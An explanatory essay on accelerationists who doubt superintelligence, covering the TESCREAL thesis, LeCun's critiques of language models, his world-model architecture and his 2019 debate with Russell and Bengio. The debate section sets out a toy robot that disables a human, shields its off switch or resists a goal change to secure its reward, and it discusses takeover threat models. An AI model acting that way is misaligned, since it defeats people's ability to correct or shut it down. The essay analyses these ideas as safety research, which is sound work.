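# AI accelerationists and boosters who reject the premises of superintelligence

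## What is the claim that AI safety advocates and accelerationists share one worldview?

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is often between two camps. AI safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and want research or rules to prevent it. Accelerationists want AI to develop faster, or at least oppose slowing it down. Since 2023, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued that these camps are two branches of one ideology and agree on most fundamentals. The claim fits some accelerationists well, but many people who want AI built quickly say that they do not expect runaway superintelligence or fear a machine takeover, and that they see AI as a tool that people design and control.

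### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, though nobody has settled the definition. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* includes this among several rival definitions. It measures economic output, so a system might meet it and still fail at things most children can do. Some boosters think the concept of AGI is confused and avoid it.

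Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. In 2026 American officials also began to use the word for AI in general, so an official who uses it may not mean AI that capable.

The usual account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion. AI systems become good enough at AI research to design better systems, which are better still at the research, and capability rises very fast once human researchers no longer limit the speed of progress. This is also called "recursive self-improvement" or "fast take-off". It is distinct from an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against human wishes. A takeover might follow an intelligence explosion, but it could also happen gradually, as people hand over one decision after another.

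The labels for people are less precise. Opponents call safety advocates "doomers", a label that covers people with quite different proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known, wants a ban. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked in 2023 for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Accelerationists include a named movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", whose founding figure is Guillaume Verdon, also known as Beff Jezos. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, from May 2026, describes accelerationists as people who largely think the existential risk of AI is low and who want unregulated development in order to reach a glorious utopia. But somebody can oppose slowing AI down without expecting a utopia, simply because she expects cheaper drugs and better software. The wider term "booster" includes anyone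 who promotes AI as a great benefit and opposes restrictions on it, with or without a philosophy of acceleration.

### Seven premises

People often ask whether somebody "believes in" superintelligence, as if this were one belief. It is at least seven.

1. Machines can surpass humans at nearly all cognitive work.
2. This is near.
3. Today's language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT) lead there, with more scale and refinement.
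4. AI improving AI will bring a sudden acceleration.
5. Such systems may pursue aims that conflict with ours.
6. They could take power.
7. A posthuman or cosmic future is at stake.

Premise 1 concerns only what is possible. A scientist who expects machines to outdo us in 2090, by a method nobody has yet invented, accepts premise 1 but rejects premises 2 and 3. Fear of takeover rests on premises 1, 5 and 6. It does not strictly depend on the sudden acceleration of premise 4, since power can shift slowly, but an acceleration would leave people less time to notice and fix a problem. It also does not depend on the cosmic stakes of premise 7, since the deaths of eight billion people would be bad enough.

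Two people can both say that AI will probably not take over and still be on opposite sides of the political argument, because they differ in how confident they are. A safety advocate can put the chance of a takeover at 5 or 10 per cent and still want strong precautions. Someone who calls the worry foolish has to defend a much lower probability.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper with Gebru. In the June 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explained that their account of why companies try to build AGI kept repeating seven long words. The letters stand for seven ideologies, in roughly the order in which they emerged.

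Transhumanism is the project of using technology to turn human beings into "posthumans", who might live indefinitely or think far better than we do. Extropianism, a libertarian version, was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians look forward to the Singularity, a moment when technology advances too quickly for people to comprehend, perhaps because of an intelligence explosion. Cosmism, in the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's modern form, adds mind uploading and the re-engineering of space and time. Rationalism here means the outlook of a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and whose members try to reason better. Effective altruism (EA) applies similar habits to the ethical question of how a person can do the most good. Longtermism, which came out of EA in the 2010s, is the view that the far future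 is a key moral priority.

Longtermists take small risks of extinction so seriously because of how many future lives could be lost. Torres reports an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives. Reducing the risk of losing that future by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, would have an expected gain of 0.01 × 10^52 × 10^-20, or 10^30 lives. The present population of the Earth is about 10^10. Almost no ordinary cause has an expected benefit that large, and Torres thinks the reasoning is dangerous because it is hard to say which means would be unjustified if the end is that valuable.

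Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Its questions, in the words of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, are how AGI came to be a dominant goal in AI and what "motivates the drive to attempt to build it". Their answer is the bundle. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists four features that the two find in all seven ideologies:

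- a common ancestry that runs back through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenics, along with communities that overlap today;
- an eschatology, meaning a belief about the final fate of humanity, with both a paradise and an apocalypse in it;
- discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ;
- influence, much of it through billionaires such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen.

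The intellectual ancestry is real enough. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But people who share intellectual ancestry or a social circle can still disagree about nearly everything. Whether safety advocates and accelerationists believe the same things depends mostly on whether they share an eschatology.

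The paper argues roughly that people who want AGI picture a machine that could solve all our problems if it has the right values, and that they expect doom if it has the wrong ones. Yet the same prominent figures who warn of doom think AGI is worth pursuing. The fear and the hope therefore come from the same picture of what AGI would be, and Gebru and Torres call the utopia and the apocalypse "two sides of the same coin".

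Gebru and Torres press this point because, they say, while the two camps argue about paradise and extinction, companies are building systems that have no defined purpose and that nobody can properly test. The harms from pollution, exploited labour and unsafe outputs fall on people who already have little power. In their view, talk of existential safety makes this worse because it lets a company present itself as a guardian of humanity's future while it ships unsafe products. They would rather see researchers build systems for well-defined tasks.

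### "Just variants"

The claims about accelerationists in particular come mostly from Torres's essays. In the June 2023 essay for Truthdig, Torres grants that doomers and accelerationists may seem to have little in common but argues that "the backdrop to the entire debate is the TESCREAL worldview". In Torres's account, everyone began with the same plan to build a superintelligent AGI and use it to reach utopia. As that goal seemed closer, some people began to worry that the AGI would turn on its makers. Others, including Andreessen, thought this very unlikely and saw delay as the real harm.

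Torres set out the comparison at length a few months later, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. OpenAI's board had just dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within a week, and the press had cast the affair as effective altruists against accelerationists. Torres allows that the camps do differ, above all on risk. Verdon gives an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability", whereas many longtermists think that an AGI with the wrong aims would kill everyone by default. Opposite policies follow. Longtermists want governments to hold back the companies until safety research catches up. Accelerationists are mostly libertarians and want advanced systems open to all, on the theory that a thousand good AGIs can keep a dangerous one in check. (This reply concedes that an AGI might be dangerous. It is an argument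 against premise 6, that such systems could take power, more than against premise 5, that their aims may conflict with ours.)

The two groups also have different ultimate goals. Verdon argues from thermodynamics that living things turn usable energy into unusable energy, that intelligent things do so more efficiently, and that a civilisation spread across galaxies would do so on the largest scale. He concludes that people should climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Longtermists, by contrast, want to maximise value, for example the total amount of happy experience. Torres rightly objects to Verdon's argument that one cannot infer what anyone ought to do from what the universe tends to do.

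Torres mainly argues that these different goals produce much the same programme. Vast numbers of happy minds would need vast amounts of energy. Toby Ord, a co-founder of EA, suggests adding a level to the Kardashev scale for a civilisation that uses the energy of the entire universe, which he puts at 4 × 10^46 watts, compared with about 12 trillion watts today. William MacAskill, another co-founder, makes a moral case for settling space, and Verdon's circle wants interstellar transport. Both camps fear stagnation and want consciousness to spread beyond the Earth, and neither thinks it very important that consciousness remain in human bodies.

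The essay's strongest evidence is what people on the safety side have admitted. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in Altman's absence, described himself as a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI. When someone asked whether there was an e/acc for everything but nuclear weapons, bioweapons and the like, Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that the usual term was "doomer". The institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with a mission to accelerate progress towards AI. Yudkowsky later changed his mind about the danger, but Torres claims he changed it about little else.

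Torres concludes from this that the two sides' visions of the future are "more or less identical" and that doomers and accelerationists are "just variants of the TESCREAL movement". Torres writes that on a map of ideologies five feet across, the two would sit about an inch apart, while the field of AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias and worker exploitation, would be about three feet from both.

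In *TESCREAL*, a reference entry on the movement, Torres adds that most of its members regard language models as stepping stones to AGI. If Torres is right, both camps accept five of the seven premises: machines can surpass us (1), this is near (2), current models lead there (3), an accelerating Singularity lies ahead (4), and the prize is a posthuman civilisation among the stars (7). They disagree about conflicting aims (5) and loss of power (6), the two premises that determine whether building superintelligence is sane.

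The evidence for a shared worldview is quite good for Verdon and the leading longtermists, since Torres quotes them extensively and the passages resemble each other. It is weaker for Andreessen, even in Torres's own quotations. He lists interstellar travel among the things AI might make possible, but his best-known moral argument is that slowing AI down is a form of murder because people will die whom AI could have saved. That argument doesn't depend on a cosmic future. The essay compares the theorists of two named movements and doesn't cover people who simply want data centres built.

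Torres has since repeated the claim. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. The suspect had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky, like most safety advocates, denounced the attack, and he put some of the blame on accelerationists. Andreessen posted about an apocalypse cult with a photograph of Charles Manson. A month later Torres told Religion News Service that the quarrel was still one "among family members who share most everything else". Torres now said the two sides differed on timing: many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence in the near future, and accelerationists think it is. Both want, in Torres's words, "to go out, colonize space, and to build a sprawling, multigalactic civilization".

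In a later defence of the acronym, Torres compares only Yudkowsky and Verdon. The one significant difference Torres finds is that Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to carry human values into the future, while Verdon does not mind which values it has as long as it is conscious. Torres attributes the hostility between them to the narcissism of small differences.

### Who counts as a member

The claim depends on who counts as a TESCREAList, and Torres's June 2023 essay in Truthdig defines the term in two ways. Near the beginning, a TESCREAList is "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle". Further down, it is "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". An investor who once funded a life-extension company and later gave money to an EA charity has links to two of the ideologies but might believe in neither. He would count as a TESCREAList only under the second definition.

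In the later defence, Torres says that nobody is a TESCREAList unless they think we ought to create posthumans, whether by transforming ourselves or by building our successors. Torres presents this as a personal reading that Gebru may not share. It is a clear test, and a better one than having links. It also changes the thesis, because members now agree by definition about wanting a posthuman future, and the open question is how many of the people who promote AI are members. Torres's bold answer is that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist.

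Gebru and Torres also qualify the claim in other ways, which people who repeat the slogan tend to leave out. In the sentence of their 2024 paper about ideologies driving the AGI race, as Jaiswal quotes it, they concede that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". In the first essay, Torres acknowledges that the profit motive drives Microsoft and Google, and calls the TESCREAL bundle the other, equally integral part of the explanation. Torres adds that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views. In the essay on accelerationism, Torres notes that many members of EA work on poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI, so "longtermists" would be a more accurate name for the camp that worries about AGI.

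There are two claims here. The first is causal, that the ideologies started the race to build AGI and keep it going. Torres makes a strong version of this claim in a reference entry, writing that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The second is about belief, that people on either side of the quarrel over AI safety hold the same worldview. If most of the engineers, investors and officials now involved had never thought about posthumans, the causal claim could still be true, but the claim about belief would be harder to defend. Writers who adopt the acronym often use it to make the claim about belief. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who shares Gebru and Torres's critical view of the bundle, wrote in Prospect that understanding it is essential to a debate that "otherwise seems esoteric, if not entirely insane".

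### A separate argument about hype

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also group boosters with doomers, but for a different reason. The two arguments are worth separating, even though Hanna works at Gebru's institute and Bender and Gebru co-wrote a well-known critique of large language models in 2021.

Bender and Hanna argue that both camps exaggerate AI. Boosters promise a machine that will transform everything, and doomers warn of one that could kill everyone, so both describe the product as enormously powerful and on its way. Bender and Hanna think it is neither. They regard the systems on sale as various kinds of automation that companies market under a flattering name, and they think predictions of doom serve as a kind of advertising, whatever the people making them intend.

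Bender and Hanna's argument requires only that both camps exaggerate what AI can do, not that they share intellectual origins or a hope of settling space. It therefore covers people the TESCREAL thesis may miss, such as a booster who oversells AI without expecting superintelligence. The two arguments also depend on different evidence. If AI systems turn out to be about as capable as boosters and doomers have said, Bender and Hanna's argument fails, but Torres's account of who believes what, and where they got those beliefs, would be unaffected.

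### Boosters who say they believe little of this

Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a time in 2023, next to "cyberpunk activist", and critics of the industry welcomed it. Other prominent boosters fit the label less well. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, dismisses both AI takeover and the intelligence explosion. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, is part of the "tech right", the technology investors, founders and officials allied with the American right. Several members of this group have been similarly dismissive of superintelligence. According to the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, even Andreessen expects AI to change the world only in the way the internet did.

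These are not marginal people, and they oppose slowing AI down about as firmly as Verdon does. If they mean what they say, they reject much of what Torres describes as common ground, not only the two premises about conflicting aims and loss of power. The condition that a TESCREAList must want a posthuman future may then exclude them altogether, in which case the thesis covers fewer of AI's promoters than the phrase "the entire debate" implies. The looser wording about links might include some of them, but only as people connected to the group who do not share its beliefs.

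## Why does Yann LeCun dismiss AI takeover and the intelligence explosion?

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, AMI Labs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, are deeply concerned about the risks of AI, but LeCun is not, as Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview for Fortune.

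LeCun gives four independent reasons. He thinks language models will never be as intelligent as people, and that engineers can build safe objectives into the systems that eventually will be. He denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and he expects progress to be slow enough for people to fix problems as they appear.

### Human-level machines without "general" intelligence

LeCun accepts that machines can surpass human intelligence, but he denies that they will do so soon. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He also imagines scientists directing AI systems that are better at research than they are. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he granted that an intelligence superior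 to ours will probably emerge, though not within three years, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

LeCun rejects the term AGI. He says people use it to mean human-level AI and wrongly assume that human intelligence is general. In his view, it is a set of skills that evolved because they helped us survive. He often cites chess, which a $30 gadget can play better than nearly all of us.

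The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a December 2025 dispute between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and called the concept "complete BS". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, much as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything computable. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

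LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems, and we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem.

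The theorems are correct, but they don't tell us much about superintelligence. Most possible problems are random noise that nobody would want to solve. A machine could outdo us at every problem we care about and still be hopeless at the rest, just as we are. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a target with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Someone who fears an AI takeover could adopt this definition and still have the same fear.

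The claim about specialisation matters more for other parts of LeCun's case. If specialists always beat generalists, one system is less likely to pull ahead of humanity in everything at once, and a machine built only to police other machines should beat a more general one. But Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system may match a specialist if it contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. Many large models already work roughly this way. Rivals of such a system would still face a general opponent, even though its parts are specialised.

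### The case against language models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Researchers call this "autoregressive" generation. LeCun argues that it has a flaw that no amount of scale can remove. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that the text cannot get back. If the errors are independent of one another, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

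P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

and this falls exponentially as n grows. His slide at a New York University seminar called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", as PPC Land, a news site, reported. In posts that a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, preserves, he adds that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a process of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a process of 1,000 steps succeeds 0.004% of the time. Halving the error rate only doubles the number of steps the system can take at any given rate of success.

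The usual objection is to the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether errors really are independent and unrecoverable, particularly in a system with a verifier, meaning something that checks the model's work. A person who writes a long proof also makes a slip every few lines, and then she rereads it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system catches and repairs 95% of its errors. The effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, and the results are very different:

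| Steps | No repair (e = 0.01) | 95% of errors repaired (e = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 0.7% |

The last row supports LeCun. Repairing a fixed share of errors delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, and to succeed 61% of the time at 10,000 steps, the system would have to repair 99.5% of its errors. But an output twenty times as long could be a working program rather than a paragraph. And where a checker can reliably tell which step failed, the system can retry that step, so errors slow the task but don't stop it from being completed. Success then depends on the rate of undetected errors, which may be far below e.

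LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that treating a model's errors as independent is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Fridman asked whether a model might instead correct itself and gravitate towards the truth, which Sawtell-Rickson thinks is a reasonable rebuttal. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* presents LeCun as arguing that a model could learn to recover only from a huge collection of its own mistakes with human corrections, many times bigger than the internet. The essay replies that, if so, the problem is the training data, not generating one token after another. Goldfeder and colleagues still repeated in February 2026 that the errors of these models "diverge exponentially with prediction length", and cited LeCun's lecture slides.

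LeCun gave Manyika a better reply. Some systems have a language model produce many candidate answers while a separate network rates them and picks the best. LeCun says these are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). They do a primitive form of search, and he thinks intelligence requires search. He says it should take place in an abstract space of ideas, whereas today's systems search through strings of words. He also grants that when the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a machine can run or check it without a human judge.

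This saves the compounding-error argument by narrowing it to a bare model that writes straight through without reviewing its work, and a developer can answer it by adding a checker. If a language model with a checker is a refinement of today's approach, the argument does not show that the present path is a dead end. If it is instead the "major redesign" that LeCun said was necessary, then that redesign has already begun, and LeCun's formula can't be used to predict where it will stop.

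LeCun has two other objections to language models that do not depend on the formula. The first is that a system that learns from text never acquires the grasp of objects and gravity that an infant has by about ten months. Text is easy to predict because there are finitely many words, so a model can give each one a probability, but nobody knows how to assign useful probabilities to all the possible next frames of a video. The second concerns what he calls the "long tail" of questions. Companies pay experts to write answers to common questions and retrain the model on them, but there are infinitely many questions, and a system that seemed clever "suddenly looks totally stupid" when asked an unusual one.

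Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun and Hassabis both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. But Hassabis is far more optimistic about what comes next. The Decoder reports that he places humanity in the foothills of the singularity, while LeCun holds that current models aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence is what you do when you don't know. Hassabis's colleague Adam Brown defended language models more directly in a debate with LeCun, arguing that simple next-token prediction at a massive scale gives rise to a complexity that people perceive as understanding.

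If LeCun is right about the physical world, that is good evidence against a robot plumber but much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which would start with AI research. Most of that research consists of mathematics and code. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that current AI only replays knowledge that humanity has already accumulated, "except for" mathematics and software development, as Park (박, 2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. These are the two fields in which a machine can check its own answers, and the two that someone would choose if they wanted AI to improve AI. Research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running, and LeCun could argue that language models will fail at this, but that is a separate claim that the compounding-error argument doesn't establish.

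### World models and guardrails

LeCun's alternative begins with what he calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. He explained in an April 2026 talk that a system with such a model can plan, even in a situation it has never met, by predicting where several courses of action would lead and choosing the best (Brown University, 2026).

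The world contains endless details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an observation into an abstract representation, and another predicts the next representation from the present one. The two networks learn together, so the encoder learns to drop whatever the predictor can't predict. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and ignores the position of every molecule. The designer has to prevent "collapse", in which the encoder ignores its input and always produces the same output, which is perfectly predictable but useless.

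*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, describes an agent that would use JEPA's predictions. A module he calls the configurator sets up all the others for the task at hand, and the agent then plans as follows.

1. The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow from those actions.
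4. The cost module gives the predicted states a score, where lower is better.
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the score, and repeats this until it finds a sequence with a low one. The modules are all differentiable, meaning that the system can calculate how a small change to any action would change the cost.
6. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, looks at the result and plans again.
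7. A short-term memory stores the states and their costs, so that the system can learn from them.

The safety of the design depends on step 4. The cost has two parts. The first is the intrinsic cost, which the designer fixes and the agent cannot change by learning. It measures what LeCun (2022) called the agent's "discomfort" in his slides for a talk, and its role is roughly that of pain and hunger in an animal. The second is a critic, which learns to predict how much intrinsic cost lies further ahead. LeCun (2023) later presented the design as "objective-driven AI". Some terms in the intrinsic cost would serve as guardrails, penalising dangerous outcomes whatever the task is.

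Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife across a room where a child is playing. It scores each route by the time taken in seconds, and a guardrail adds 100 if the blade comes within a metre of a person. The robot picks the route with the lowest score. The short route takes 20 seconds but passes the child, so it scores 120, while the long route avoids her and scores 35. The robot therefore takes the long route, without needing a training example of doing so. A language model has no comparable mechanism. Its developers fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour and hope that it generalises, and LeCun told the New York University seminar that such models "are not controllable".

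The objection is that somebody has to write the guardrail correctly. If the designer sets the penalty at 10, the short route scores 30 and the robot carries the knife past the child. If the penalty is right but the perception module fails to recognise a child under a blanket, the robot does the same. The guardrail applies only to the states that the world model predicts, so it also fails where those predictions are wrong. A planner that searches hard for low scores will tend to find those states. Penalties for deceiving people, or for gaining too much influence over them, are much harder to write down than a penalty for carrying a blade near a person.

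LeCun and his supporters say that his architecture leads to AI that is controllable, kind and empathetic. The essay *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that it might, but only if somebody first solves a hard, unsolved technical problem with the intrinsic cost module.

LeCun's general answer, which he gave as early as 2019, is that people will get some objectives wrong and then correct them. He said then that an autonomous system's objective would need a trainable part, so that its handlers could teach it to behave. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a guardrail that is safe because nothing can change it. A fixed guardrail protects against an agent that drifts into bad behaviour, but it also preserves the designer's mistakes. If people can update the guardrail, they can correct those mistakes, but the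 designer then has to make sure that the agent doesn't interfere with the updates.

LeCun told his Paris audience that only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warns of, and that language models are nowhere near that level. Alliancy's reporter concluded that the world models LeCun intends to build would then be the ones to worry about. LeCun's argument that language models are a dead end is therefore reassuring only until his own research programme succeeds, after which safety would depend entirely on the guardrails in his design.

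### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun's best-known argument about takeover is that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate," he said on the podcast of December 2025. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had made the same point in a 2019 Scientific American article, writing that intelligence does not create a drive for domination any more than horns do. Humans compete for status because we evolved as social animals. Orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary, show little interest in dominating others.

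LeCun's account of human nature seems right, but well-informed safety advocates argue that AI would seek power as a means to other goals rather than for its own sake. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay running and gain resources, because both help it achieve the goal. This argument is called instrumental convergence. When LeCun posted his article on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds replied that an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, since it can't trade if it is off. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined the debate, as did Bengio. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange, which is still the most detailed public test of LeCun's view.

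Russell offered a toy model in the form of a Markov decision process, which describes a choice mathematically as a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with known probabilities, and rewards. In his model, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Let p be the chance of being switched off, and let the coffee be worth 1. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button whenever p is above zero. The model includes no hatred or survival instinct. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

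LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would be stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared it to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which he accepted was true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

The brakes can be added to the toy model as a penalty, c, that the robot incurs whenever it disables a human. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − c, and the robot leaves the human alone as long as c is greater than p. A large enough penalty therefore solves the problem as Russell posed it. Zador argued that a robot that attacks people might also provoke retaliation, which makes pressing the button less attractive. He added that an all-powerful robot would have other options, such as putting a forcefield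 around its off switch.

That suggestion supports Russell's argument, because if the designer has penalised only the disabling of humans, the forcefield carries no penalty and earns the robot the full 1. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one outcome safety researchers want to avoid. A designer would have to penalise every way of reaching the same result, including ways she hasn't thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to sell AI before they have got it right.

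LeCun also replied that a robot that has delivered the coffee no longer has a reason to protect itself, so people can switch it off then. This works once a task is finished, but not during the task, and not for the stock-market AI, whose task doesn't end. He also thought that even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, since a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. That is true, but a hostile machine could also use a virus against people.

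LeCun also proposed a defensive machine whose only job is to stop rogue AI. He said it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones", and compared it to a police force with jurisdiction only over machines. Bengio understood Russell to worry that such a machine could also have the wrong values, and would have weapons. The defence also works only if somebody builds the machine before it is needed, gives it comparable resources and can recognise a rogue AI.

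Russell's strongest reply to LeCun's argument about brakes was that people leave them out all the time. He gave the example of Facebook, where LeCun worked. The company had set its systems to maximise clicks and later the time people spent in the app. LeCun had mentioned that it stopped doing both. Russell asked why it had stopped, if not because the objectives were wrong. The platform was not super-smart, but it reached billions of people, and its designers had still given it the wrong objective.

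LeCun found the story unremarkable, because bad side effects had emerged and people had dealt with them, as societies have always done. He argued that we already teach children, pass laws and regulate corporations, which he called super-intelligent entities, and that machines should be easier to govern because we can modify their objectives directly. He admitted that we sometimes fail to control corporations and governments, and considered this a more immediate existential threat than AI. But he also said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it, and said the fossil-fuel companies that caused it had outwitted the rest of humanity for decades.

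By the end, LeCun had written down what he thought the two of them agreed on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change objectives, must do so whenever bad effects emerge, and should have an easy way to train the finer points by interaction, as they do with children. He thought the remaining risk was that people would accidentally build a system with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that they "somehow" cannot modify.

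The coffee robot shows why this crucial "somehow" is less mysterious than LeCun implies. Suppose that people intend to change the robot's goal from coffee to tea. No coffee would arrive, just as if the robot were switched off, so a planner that understands this has the same reason to prevent the change. Bengio similarly argued that future systems might surpass us in ways that "foil our attempts" to set their objectives. LeCun answered that we could then build equally powerful systems to set the objectives, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a network that learns to judge another's output. Bengio thought this needed much more research, because in his technical experience such learned judges tend to be biased and optimising against a fixed one does not work. The same problems apply to the 2022 architecture, whose planner optimises against a fixed cost and a learned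 critic.

LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers train a system in advance to meet an objective, he said, and it then carries out its task with no regard to that objective, so it cannot depart from it on its own. Until somebody had a design for an autonomous machine, he and Russell were "arguing about the sex of angels". This was a fair description of the systems of the time, but three years later LeCun published a design for an autonomous machine in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its behaviour would be "driven by intrinsic objectives" (quoted in Wollowski 2024) and not by hard-wired programs or external rewards. Russell's argument applied to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which includes a planner like LeCun's that minimises an intrinsic cost.

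Neither man won the argument outright. Russell's theorem applies to a model he chose and does not show that any real machine will press the button. LeCun is right that designers can change the result by adding the right terms to the machine's objective. But the lack of a drive to dominate gives no protection by itself, so his slogan about intelligence and domination does not rebut instrumental convergence. His position depends on people specifying the safeguards well enough, or noticing and fixing their flaws in time.

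Bengio suggested during the exchange that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell might not be. Taken literally, that figure leaves a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people, which is an expected loss of eight million. Two people could agree on every technical point and still disagree about whether that risk is acceptable.

### Jet engines and gradual progress

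LeCun often compares AI safety to jet engine safety. In June 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). Turbojets did not exist in 1930, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. In Seoul in October 2026 he went further and said that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets.

The comparison contains two claims. The first is that nobody can do useful safety work before there is a design to work on. This is partly right, since much of an engine's safety depends on the metal in its turbine blades and how often mechanics inspect it, which nobody could have worked out in 1930. But some facts about a technology are clear before anybody builds it. Anyone in 1930 could have said that a faster aircraft would hit the ground harder. Russell defended his argument in the same way, saying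 that we don't need to know how a future system will pursue its objective more successfully to see that a wrong objective would then do more damage. LeCun has also had a design of his own since 2022, so people can ask whether that design is safe.

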